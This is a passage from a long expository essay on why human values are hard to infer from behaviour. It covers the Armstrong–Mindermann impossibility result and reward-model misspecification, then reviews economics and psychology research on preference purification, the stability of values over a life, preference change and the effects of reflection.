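- the negatives of both parts of the greedy pair, so that the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and whatever the person does has a reward of −1.

In the dieter's case, these are three readings of her behaviour: she acts from habit, she always acts for the best, or she always acts for the worst. The complexity of a pair here means its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

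1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy, whatever it is, and the program that writes it.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add a few lines that turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does" and "take the action with the highest reward".

The degenerate pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of the added instructions, which is small. So a realistic account of the dieter cannot be much simpler than the claim that she never makes a mistake. It also cannot be much simpler than its own negative, because a very short instruction can reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward function. If she wants to avoid cake in the realistic account, she wants to eat it in the negative.

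Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic pairs are considerably more complex than degenerate ones. A realistic pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases, such as how much a random number changes what a person would pay for wine and, separately, for chocolate. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, which they regard as an indication, not a proof. If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs. Even if it is false, Occam's razor cannot distinguish a realistic pair from its negative, so the main conclusion still holds.

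### What a wrong guess could cost

Regret, in this context, is the amount by which a course of action falls short of the best one available, as measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a similar problem. Whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible:

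max over *R* of Reg(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *π*′ and *R* of Reg(*π*′, *R*).

Suppose an assistant has to serve either cake or fruit, and the guest gives one of them a reward of 1 and the other −1. Serving the wrong one produces a regret of 2, the maximum. If the assistant knows nothing about the guest and always serves cake, he risks the full 2. Tossing a coin reduces his expected regret to 1, half the maximum, and no other method guarantees a lower expected regret.

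This bound describes the worst case. It covers every possible reward function, regardless of how likely each one is, so it is not an estimate of how much an ordinary assistant would lose. For example, someone who knew that most guests who decline dessert do not secretly want it could expect to do better than a coin flip.

### What the result depends on

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the realistic pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. They reply that any reasonable language has short instructions for applying a function, reversing a sign and finding the largest of several numbers, and that their proof needs little more than these. That seems right for ordinary programming languages. To design a language that favours the realistic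 pair, someone would already have to know which pair is realistic.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three but admit mixtures, such as a pair in which the dieter acts from habit in half of her situations and chooses perfectly in the rest.

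The same argument applies to physics, but it matters less there. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and someone could construct a degenerate pair with a "law" that produces the actual history of the universe from any starting point. This is no reason to give up physics, because the two explanations agree about what happens, and for most purposes that is enough. An assistant who wants to help the dieter needs more than a prediction of what she will do, because what he should do depends on which explanation he accepts.

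Armstrong sometimes draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. His post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* begins by saying that neither humans nor other agents have values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. But if someone says that she multiplied two whole numbers and got 12, a listener cannot tell whether they were 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, but she still had two particular numbers in mind. Similarly, the dieter may have definite wants that her behaviour does not reveal.

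Evidence other than behaviour might reveal what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is even better. Calling is the right move in both cases, so it does not show which explanation is true. But someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she would call when she expected to win or to lose.

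This only works if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents, which is a hard problem for a human brain. It may also fail for simpler agents. In the same post, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses the switch again. That is its whole program. One can say that it wants to follow the switch, or that it wants to press the first button and the switch makes it malfunction, and the program does not favour either. (It may be more natural to say that the machine wants nothing.)

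### Assumptions that people share

People often agree on what someone wants and whether they have made a mistake. If the dieter had joined a slimming club and thrown away her biscuits, nearly everyone would say that she wanted to avoid cake and gave in. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a machine with a few of them could infer the rest from data.

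This is a good reply to the degenerate readings, since nobody believes that a person wants the opposite of everything she does. It helps less when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A machine that learnt its normative assumptions from one group of people would therefore adopt that group's view of other people's mistakes.

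*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that supply the assumptions in another way, by starting with tasks in which researchers already know what people want. For example, everyone assumes that drivers do not want to hit obstacles, so a program can estimate a driver's skill from how often she hits them, and then allow for that skill level when inferring her other aims. These methods require people to make similar mistakes in the new task and the old one. They are also hard to apply to questions where nobody yet knows what people want.

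Another approach, computational rationality, treats apparent mistakes as the best a person can do with limited resources. *More Than Irrational* (2025) applies it to people with limited memory. A person who can't remember whether she locked the door is behaving sensibly when she walks back to check. Armstrong and Mindermann think the approach could in theory explain many biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, but they point out that this explanation would assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not.

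### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model of how someone plans leads to nearly correct values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a simple example of how this can fail. A simulated person moves around a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She is short-sighted and can see only the bottom reward, so she goes there. A program that assumes she sees the whole grid and makes only random errors concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, which may be false. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the program was given the type of bias a person had, the bias sometimes made her wants easier to infer.

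Researchers can also make the opposite error and find a bias that isn't there. Psychologists who study learning from random feedback often report that people give too much weight to good news and to evidence for what they already believe. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) applied the usual model to simulated learners who had neither bias and updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The fitted model still showed both biases, because an ideal learner changes her mind less as evidence accumulates, while the model has a constant learning rate. People may in fact have these biases, but the usual method can't show that they do.

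*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the problem more generally. It examines the three planners that programs most often assume. One always chooses the best action, and the other two allow for random variation. The paper measures error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite reward functions are at a distance of 1. With any of these planners, even the slightest mistake about how much the person discounts the future can produce an error of about 0.5, which means the inferred reward function is almost unrelated to the true one.

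If we add a bonus to a person's reward function for arriving in some situation, and a penalty for leaving it that is sized to match her discount rate, the two cancel and her behaviour does not change. An observer therefore can't tell whether the bonus is there. At any other discount rate the two do not fully cancel, and because the bonus can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh everything she really cares about.

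So even the correct planner does not fully determine the reward function. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that an observer can deduce what a person wants from her behaviour and her planner, but the observer would need to know more. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it would be enough to also know of some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. Like a normative assumption, this knowledge has to come from outside the data.

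These results do not show that ordinary errors are disastrous. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but they had to design them for the purpose. They showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. If those assumptions hold, better psychology should gradually improve the inferences. Skalse and Abate are more cautious and recommend testing inferred reward functions carefully or combining them with other kinds of data.

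The problem already affects how companies train language models. They commonly ask people which of two responses is better and assume that the answers reflect a hidden reward function plus random error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting the assumed level of a person's rationality to the responses she is comparing, but someone still has to decide which comparisons make people unreliable.

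### The same dispute in economics

Economists ran into this problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on details that seem to have no bearing on what they want. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or some money, so they faced the same choice. The difference seems to have no good reason, but we cannot tell from these choices whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

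Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for instance, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they assume a planner that is rational except for a list of known faults.

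Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who use this approach explain departures from rationality by psychology, but don't explain what psychological process would give the inner agent consistent preferences.

Infante and colleagues illustrate the objection with Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. He would choose the same food wherever it stood only if reasoning could establish how much enjoyment is worth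 how much health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that it always can. When it cannot, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does.

This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which allows that Joe may have a definite ranking that nobody can infer from his behaviour. If Infante and colleagues are right, he may have no ranking to infer, and his values on this question would then be underdefined even with every mistake removed. But their objection doesn't apply to every case. They accept that a household that pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, because price alone determines which option is better, whatever anyone's psychology.

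Hausman disputed Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's account of his view, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The econ within or the econ above* also defends purification, arguing that it needs no inner agent if economists treat rationality as structural, meaning that it concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and not how she reasons her way to them. This avoids the implausible psychology, but a student could make her two prices for the mug fit together by settling on $3, $7 or anything between, so economists would need something else in her attitudes to favour one of these prices.

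Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. They suggest fitting those answers to a model that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses, then removing both so that the corrected preferences weigh each outcome by its actual probability. Infante and colleagues doubt that this corrects an error. People often care more about the difference between 99 percent and certainty than about the difference between 10 and 11 percent, even immediately after hearing the correct probabilities, so they are not mistaken about what the probabilities are.

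Infante and colleagues would accept the same calculation as what they call regularisation, in which the doctor fits untidy answers to a model she can use, without claiming that the result was in the patient's mind all along. They compare it to an economist whose model gives every worker one home and who must pick an address for a worker with two. A doctor who used a different model could choose a different treatment from the same answers without misunderstanding the patient.

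## How values change over a life

A doctor who relies on a patient's old survey answers also assumes that the patient would still give them. The values of whole populations do change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, dropped the question. But this could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if older people died and younger people with different views took their place. To find out whether individuals change their values, researchers have to question the same people several times over a period of years.

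### Basic values

Psychologists who study how values change over a life commonly use Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere share ten basic values but rank them differently. Most of these values fall into two pairs of opposing groups. Openness to change, which covers independence and excitement, opposes conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of power and achievement, opposes self-transcendence, which is concern for other people and the wider world.

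Researchers usually measure stability by the correlation between two surveys of the same people. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, so that the person who cared most about security still does, and 0 if the first survey doesn't help predict the second. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for twelve years. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, describe an Australian study by Bardi and colleagues.

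| Study | Time between surveys | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Leijen and colleagues | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 4 years | 0.69 on average, then 0.77 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 2 years | from 0.26 (power) to 0.58 (self-direction) |

The Dutch correlations are modest, but they fall little with time, from 0.53 after one year to 0.44 after twelve. If the answers were exact and every gap between surveys brought new and lasting changes, a correlation of 0.53 over each of the six gaps would leave only about 0.02 after twelve years. So most of the difference between one survey and the next is probably measurement error or passing mood. If nobody's values changed in the first year, the one-year correlation would be below 1 only because of error and mood. Correcting for these would give a twelve-year correlation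 between the underlying values of roughly 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83. It would be lower if some values did change in that first year.

Young people's values change most. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, who were between 16 and 28 at the start. The millennials came to care more about security, independence and other people, and less about excitement and power, though there were only 106 of them. In two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that values kept developing until about age 40. On average, conservation and self-transcendence rose with age and self-enhancement fell.

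Even large life events seem to make little difference to where most people stand relative to others in their values. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, found moderate to high stability through such transitions and only small changes. These studies may somewhat overstate stability, since people whose lives are changing are plausibly more likely to stop answering surveys. Only 24 percent of the original Dutch sample completed every wave.

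### Attitudes that return to a settled point

Kiley and Vaisey asked whether changes last. They used General Social Survey panels that interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Suppose a woman answers no to a question in the first interview and yes in the second. If she has changed her mind, she should say yes again in the third. If she has a settled view, one of her two answers was a lapse, and since nobody knows which, her third answer is equally likely to match either. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer from the first two, *y*₁ and *y*₂, with the formula

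α + *β*[*φy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*y*₁].

Here *α* is a constant and *β* measures how well earlier answers predict later ones. If both earlier answers are equally informative, *φ* is 0.5, as expected if views are settled. If only the more recent of the two matters, *φ* is 1.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 questions and scales they examined, and for most of the others *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6. When asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of these changes were lapses, about 129 people should have kept the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That is slightly too low, because some of the 129 may also have changed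 their minds for good. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the rest of the 257 did so by chance, then about 37 people really changed, still under 2 percent of the sample.

Most of the exceptions have an obvious cause. Confidence in the executive branch changed durably when a new president took office, because people were then judging a different government. Changes in churchgoing tended to last, perhaps because a person who starts going to church makes friends there. Answers to all six questions about gay rights changed durably in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. On several questions, including whether most people can be trusted, lasting change appeared only among people aged 30 or under.

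Measurement error looks the same as a temporary change of mind, so this method can miss some lasting change. It also misses any shift that moves everyone equally in the same direction. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical model in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They found that assuming settled views gave a better fit for 71 percent of 536 sets of answers, while assuming lasting change gave a better fit for 16 percent, and the rest were unclear. They add that settled views could still change if circumstances did.

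Four years is also a short part of a life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six long-running panels and found strong evidence that people change durably as they grow older, though these changes are small compared with the lasting differences between people. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers had disagreed because they asked whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, they found that change was common but usually small.

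When nobody sets out to change them, most adults' broad values and political attitudes move little over several years, and much of the apparent movement is temporary. These findings limit the claim that human values are changeable, but they are weaker evidence on whether values are underdefined. A person who has never thought about a question and answers it almost at random will also show no lasting change, because she has no view to change. Stable broad values can also leave a particular choice open, as they seem to for people who change their minds about which patient should get a kidney.

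### Predicting one's own future values

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that if someone who wants to act on a person's future values asks her to predict them, she will expect too little change. In studies with more than 19,000 people, participants of every age expected their personality, values and tastes to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed over the past ten. In another study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

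Most of these comparisons involve different people, and they depend on memory. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, the 30-year-olds' predictions could be right. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues checked the memories against an American panel that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and the remembered and measured changes were similar in size. They had no equivalent check for values, and the panel studies of values suggest that expecting little change is often reasonable.

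People's predictions can also understate change even when they are under no illusion about it. Suppose a woman rates excitement at 4 out of 7 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 5. Her best single prediction is 4, which the researchers would record as no change, although she is certain that her rating will move by a point. A better test would be to ask people how likely they are to change and later check whether they do.

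### Choices that change preferences

Choosing something may make a person like it more. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to take home, and then rate them all again. On average, the ratings of the chosen appliance rose and those of the rejected one fell. Psychologists usually explained this by saying that giving up something good is uncomfortable, and that a person can reduce the discomfort by deciding it was not so good.

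For more than fifty years, hardly anyone noticed a statistical problem with this design. Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that a choice also gives new information about what the person already preferred. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a toaster to a radio. Her exact ratings would be 5.5 and 4.5, but she first rates both at 5. She chooses the toaster, then rates both items accurately. The gap between her ratings has grown by one point, although her preference has not changed. Chen and Risen found that such gaps also grew when people gave both ratings before making any choice.

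Later experiments removed this problem, for example by subtracting the change that appears when both ratings come before the choice. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 such studies and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) avoided the problem differently, by telling people that they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see. In fact no destinations had been shown, so the choices could not reveal existing preferences. People still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer had chosen for them.

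Choice therefore seems to change preferences, though by less than the early experiments suggested. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), this happens mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. That gives some support to Armstrong's guess that a position someone took up almost by accident can stick. It also makes path dependence more likely, since two people who start out equally unsure and happen to choose differently may both end up glad of their choice. However, most of these experiments concern choices between things like snacks or holidays, which may be a poor guide to how people form moral or political values.

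### Wants that fit what is available

The philosopher Jon Elster describes a different mechanism in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that people unintentionally adjust to fit what they can have. A woman who could never have gone to university may sincerely say that she does not want to go. Satisfying that preference would leave her excluded, and the problem would not show up in a survey of her preferences.

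Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those a person acquires by learning. If a woman prefers village life because she has tried both village and city, she should still prefer it when offered a flat in the city. If she prefers it only because she cannot leave, the preference may disappear once she can. Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from the results of deliberate efforts to want less, such as a Stoic's, because a person making such an effort chooses which wants to keep.

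But adjusting to what is possible is often sensible, and nobody does it entirely on purpose. A man who has slowly stopped wanting to be a professional footballer by 35 has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, but it would be odd to count his earlier ambition as what he really wants. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that such preferences can give a person good reasons to act if she would endorse them on reflection. This works for the man, but it helps less with the woman who could not go to university, because the upbringing that shaped her preference may also have shaped what she would endorse. We probably need a view about which limits are unfair to tell the two cases apart, and we can't get that view from either person's preferences.

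### Which self's preferences count

Even when a person's values change without pressure or bad luck, someone deciding what is good for her may have to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. Paul says a woman cannot decide by imagining how much she would value being a parent, because she does not yet know what it is like and her values may change. She can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. But people sensibly choose unfamiliar medical treatments based on what happened to other patients, and a woman could similarly learn from other parents. Paul replies that this would mean settling a very personal decision by statistics about other people.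 The panel evidence also suggests that most people's broad values stay fairly stable through such events, though Schwartz's list of values does not include a parent's love for a particular child.

People sometimes set out to acquire a value. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student cannot yet act out of that love, so she acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which she knows are incomplete and expects to understand better later. On this view, the value she is trying to acquire explains her efforts, so her later self has a kind of authority over her present one. But a new member of a sect could describe his efforts to believe in the same way. Callard can answer that the music is worth loving and the sect's teachings are not worth believing. That answer depends on the worth of the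 value, so an observer who is unsure of that worth cannot simply defer to the later self.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. Now that he has lost it, most people would say he has no reason to write poems, however strong the desire was and however long it lasted. This is a problem for the view that a rational person should give equal weight to her past, present and future desires. But many people honour a dead relative's wishes about her funeral, so it doesn't seem right to dismiss a wish just because it is past.

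In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that her promise was to the young man and that the older man can't release her from it. Yet the older man has to live with the result, and a young fanatic could bind his future self in the same way.

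Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, makes the conflict more precise with the example of an artist who might become a banker. The artist has meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have, and would rather be poor and love art than be rich and care only about finance. Voorhoeve gives the best life a person can imagine a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, and uses choices between lotteries to set the values of other lives. The artist values his present struggling life at 0.8, because he would be indifferent between it and an 80 percent chance of the best life with a 20 percent chance of the worst. He values becoming a successful banker, with a banker's preferences, at only 0.3, but if he became one, he would value that life at 1.

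If we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, becoming a banker improves his life from 0.8 to 1. That ignores his wish to go on loving art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, it makes him worse off. But then, once he is a contented banker, we would have to count turning him back into an artist as a benefit, although he would see it as a loss. An AI system able to change its user's preferences would face the same choice. Voorhoeve assumes that both sets of preferences already reflect full information and clear thinking, so more of either would not help. (A mere change of taste causes no such trouble. If a woman who only wants pleasure comes to prefer steak to fish, we can judge both meals by the pleasure they give her.)

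Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise in which a person weights her past, present and future selves and chooses the option with the highest weighted average value. To apply this to the artist, suppose the banker would value the struggling artist's life at 0.1, and let *w* be the weight on the artist's preferences. Staying an artist scores 0.8*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), and becoming a banker scores 0.3*w* + (1 − *w*). The artist should stay an artist if *w* is more than about 0.64.

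So the weights decide the answer, and the artist and the banker would probably disagree about them. If he remains an artist, the banker will never exist, and it is unclear why a merely possible person should have any weight. The calculation also assumes that 1 means the same to both of them. Voorhoeve objects in particular to weighting by time, which would imply that someone who loved art for 30 years and has been a banker for 10 would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, even if he now saw no value in them.

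Voorhoeve prefers to judge welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family, success in one's main projects, and the means to keep or develop the values one wants. Critics usually object that a single list with fixed weights overrides each person's own view of her life. He replies that once preferences can change, no measure based on them fully respects her view either. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks preferences avoid the problem, but whoever uses the list still has to decide how much each good counts. For example, an artist might do better as a banker on wealth and success but worse on keeping the values he wants to have.

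## What people change when they reflect

Unlike Voorhoeve's artist, most people have not thought everything through, and their values might become clear if they did. Suppose a woman's answer to a question depends on its wording, so she thinks about it for a week and settles on one answer. She may have uncovered a value she held all along, or she may have created one, in which case a different book or friend that week could have led her to the other answer. Her answer may also still be unstable, so that another week of thought would change it again.

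To tell these apart, researchers can ask her again later. They can also randomly assign people to start with different wordings or hear different arguments, then check whether the groups still differ after thinking.

| If reflection... | A person who answers again later | Groups that started differently |
|---|---|---|
| uncovers a settled value | gives the same answer | end up alike |
| creates a value | gives the same answer | may stay different |
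| has no consistent direction | often changes her answer again | move in ways that mostly cancel out |

If reflection uncovers values people already hold, those with different settled values should still disagree afterwards, but groups formed at random should end up with the same mixture of answers. Agreement between people who began with different values would be a much stronger result, and coherent extrapolated volition requires it. Groups could also end up alike because they all read the same persuasive book, but that would be creating values rather than uncovering them.

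### Showing people their own inconsistent choices

Economists have tested reflection mostly on choices between gambles, because decision theory has precise rules, called axioms, that rational choices are supposed to obey. One of the most disputed is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais attacked the principle with choices like these, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets:

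| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich, but prefer D to C, because both are unlikely to pay and D has the bigger prize. These preferences break the principle, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. When Allais put such a problem to Savage in 1952, Savage broke his own principle. On reflection, he changed one of his choices and concluded that he had corrected an error.

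In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would come to the same conclusion. They gave 29 people an argument for the position they had not taken, then let them choose again. The choices that Allais had defended were still the most common. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but a later replication with 147 people and real payments had a similar result, with 60 people breaking the principle before reading an argument and 61 afterwards.

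Many people changed their answers, which the totals don't show. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading the argument against it. Some of them would probably have switched without reading any argument, since people often change their answers when a choice is close. But if most people had a settled view for reflection to uncover, one argument should have worked far better than the other, and the difference was modest.

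*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes another of Slovic and Tversky's experiments, in which people read the arguments for and against the principle before choosing. The participants found the argument against it more compelling, but most of them still chose as the principle requires on Allais's problem.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found more support for Savage's side. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Anyone who adopted this rule let the experimenters make that last choice for them, with real money at stake. About 85 percent of people adopted each of the six standard rules, while only about 10 percent adopted rules that required the opposite. But people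 who adopted a rule went on to break it about as often as people who had not adopted it.

The experimenters then showed each person, side by side, the rule she had adopted and the choices she had made that broke it. She could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both.

| Rule | Number of conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
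| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

When people resolved a conflict, they usually did so in favour of the rule. Support was weaker for the independence rule, a close relative of Savage's principle, and people left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. In an online version with 500 people, those who had adopted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts. Those who had adopted the opposite rule, which there is no good reason to follow, also changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent, so some people apparently follow a rule just because they have picked it.

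Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person would give it up once they understood that it conflicted with a rule. That seems reasonable for transitivity, but the revision doesn't show what the person originally preferred. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can become transitive by reversing any one of the three choices, and each reversal gives a different ranking. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had switched them all to follow it. This participant seems to have lacked a preference in those cases and taken one from the rule.

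If people uncover an existing ranking when they reflect, they should arrive at the same one a month later. Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same investment might appear once as a series of gambles and once as a single gamble with the same odds. The experimenters showed the students pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense for the two to differ. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole exercise.

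These students revised 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs but only 2 percent of the consistent pairs included as a check, so they were not changing their answers merely because someone asked. Over the two sessions, the share of pairs that were inconsistent fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. However, students broke one rule about as often at the end (14.2 percent) as at the start (13.9 percent). That rule requires a person to make the same choice whether she reached the decision by turning down a safe option or started there. For some people, breaking it may be a considered preference rather than a mistake.

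Agreement between the two sessions improved much less. Students made the same choice in both sessions 68 percent of the time before reconsidering and 72 percent afterwards. Most faced different sums of money the second time, which could justify choosing differently. But among the fifth or so who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from about 73 to 78 percent. If their revised choices had reflected settled preferences with few errors, those choices should have differed between sessions about as often as equivalent choices differed within a session, which was 8 percent of the time by the end. They differed 22 percent of the time. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of choices, and some students were probably indifferent between the options, but the gap is large.

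Reconsidering therefore seems to have removed some errors, since agreement rose, but also to have let many students become consistent in one way in the first session and in another way in the second. Students said they had made a mistake at first for 46 percent of revisions, and for 38 percent they chose the statement "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues interpret the latter answer as students coming to understand their preferences better, though the statement itself describes a change in what they want.

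### When giving reasons makes things worse

Thinking about a choice can also make it worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

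Wilson and Schooler suggest that a person who looks for reasons may base her choice on features that matter little. When she evaluates many features, she finds some good and some bad points in every option, so they all start to look average.

Expert opinion is an odd standard for judging taste in jam, since a student who likes runny jam has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that people's attitudes after listing reasons could be better informed. But they also measured how satisfied people later were with their own choices. When choosing a poster to take home, people who had first thought about their reasons tended to pick a different type from people who had just chosen. Three weeks later they were also less satisfied with it, which suggests that thinking about reasons had produced a preference that did not last.

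Yet giving reasons can also make people less sensitive to wording. Benjamin and colleagues review two sets of experiments in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between risky options described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The effect of the wording disappeared in one set and shrank in the other. So giving reasons may help a person answer consistently and still lead her to pick a poster she will soon regret.

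### An ethics class and a weekend of politics

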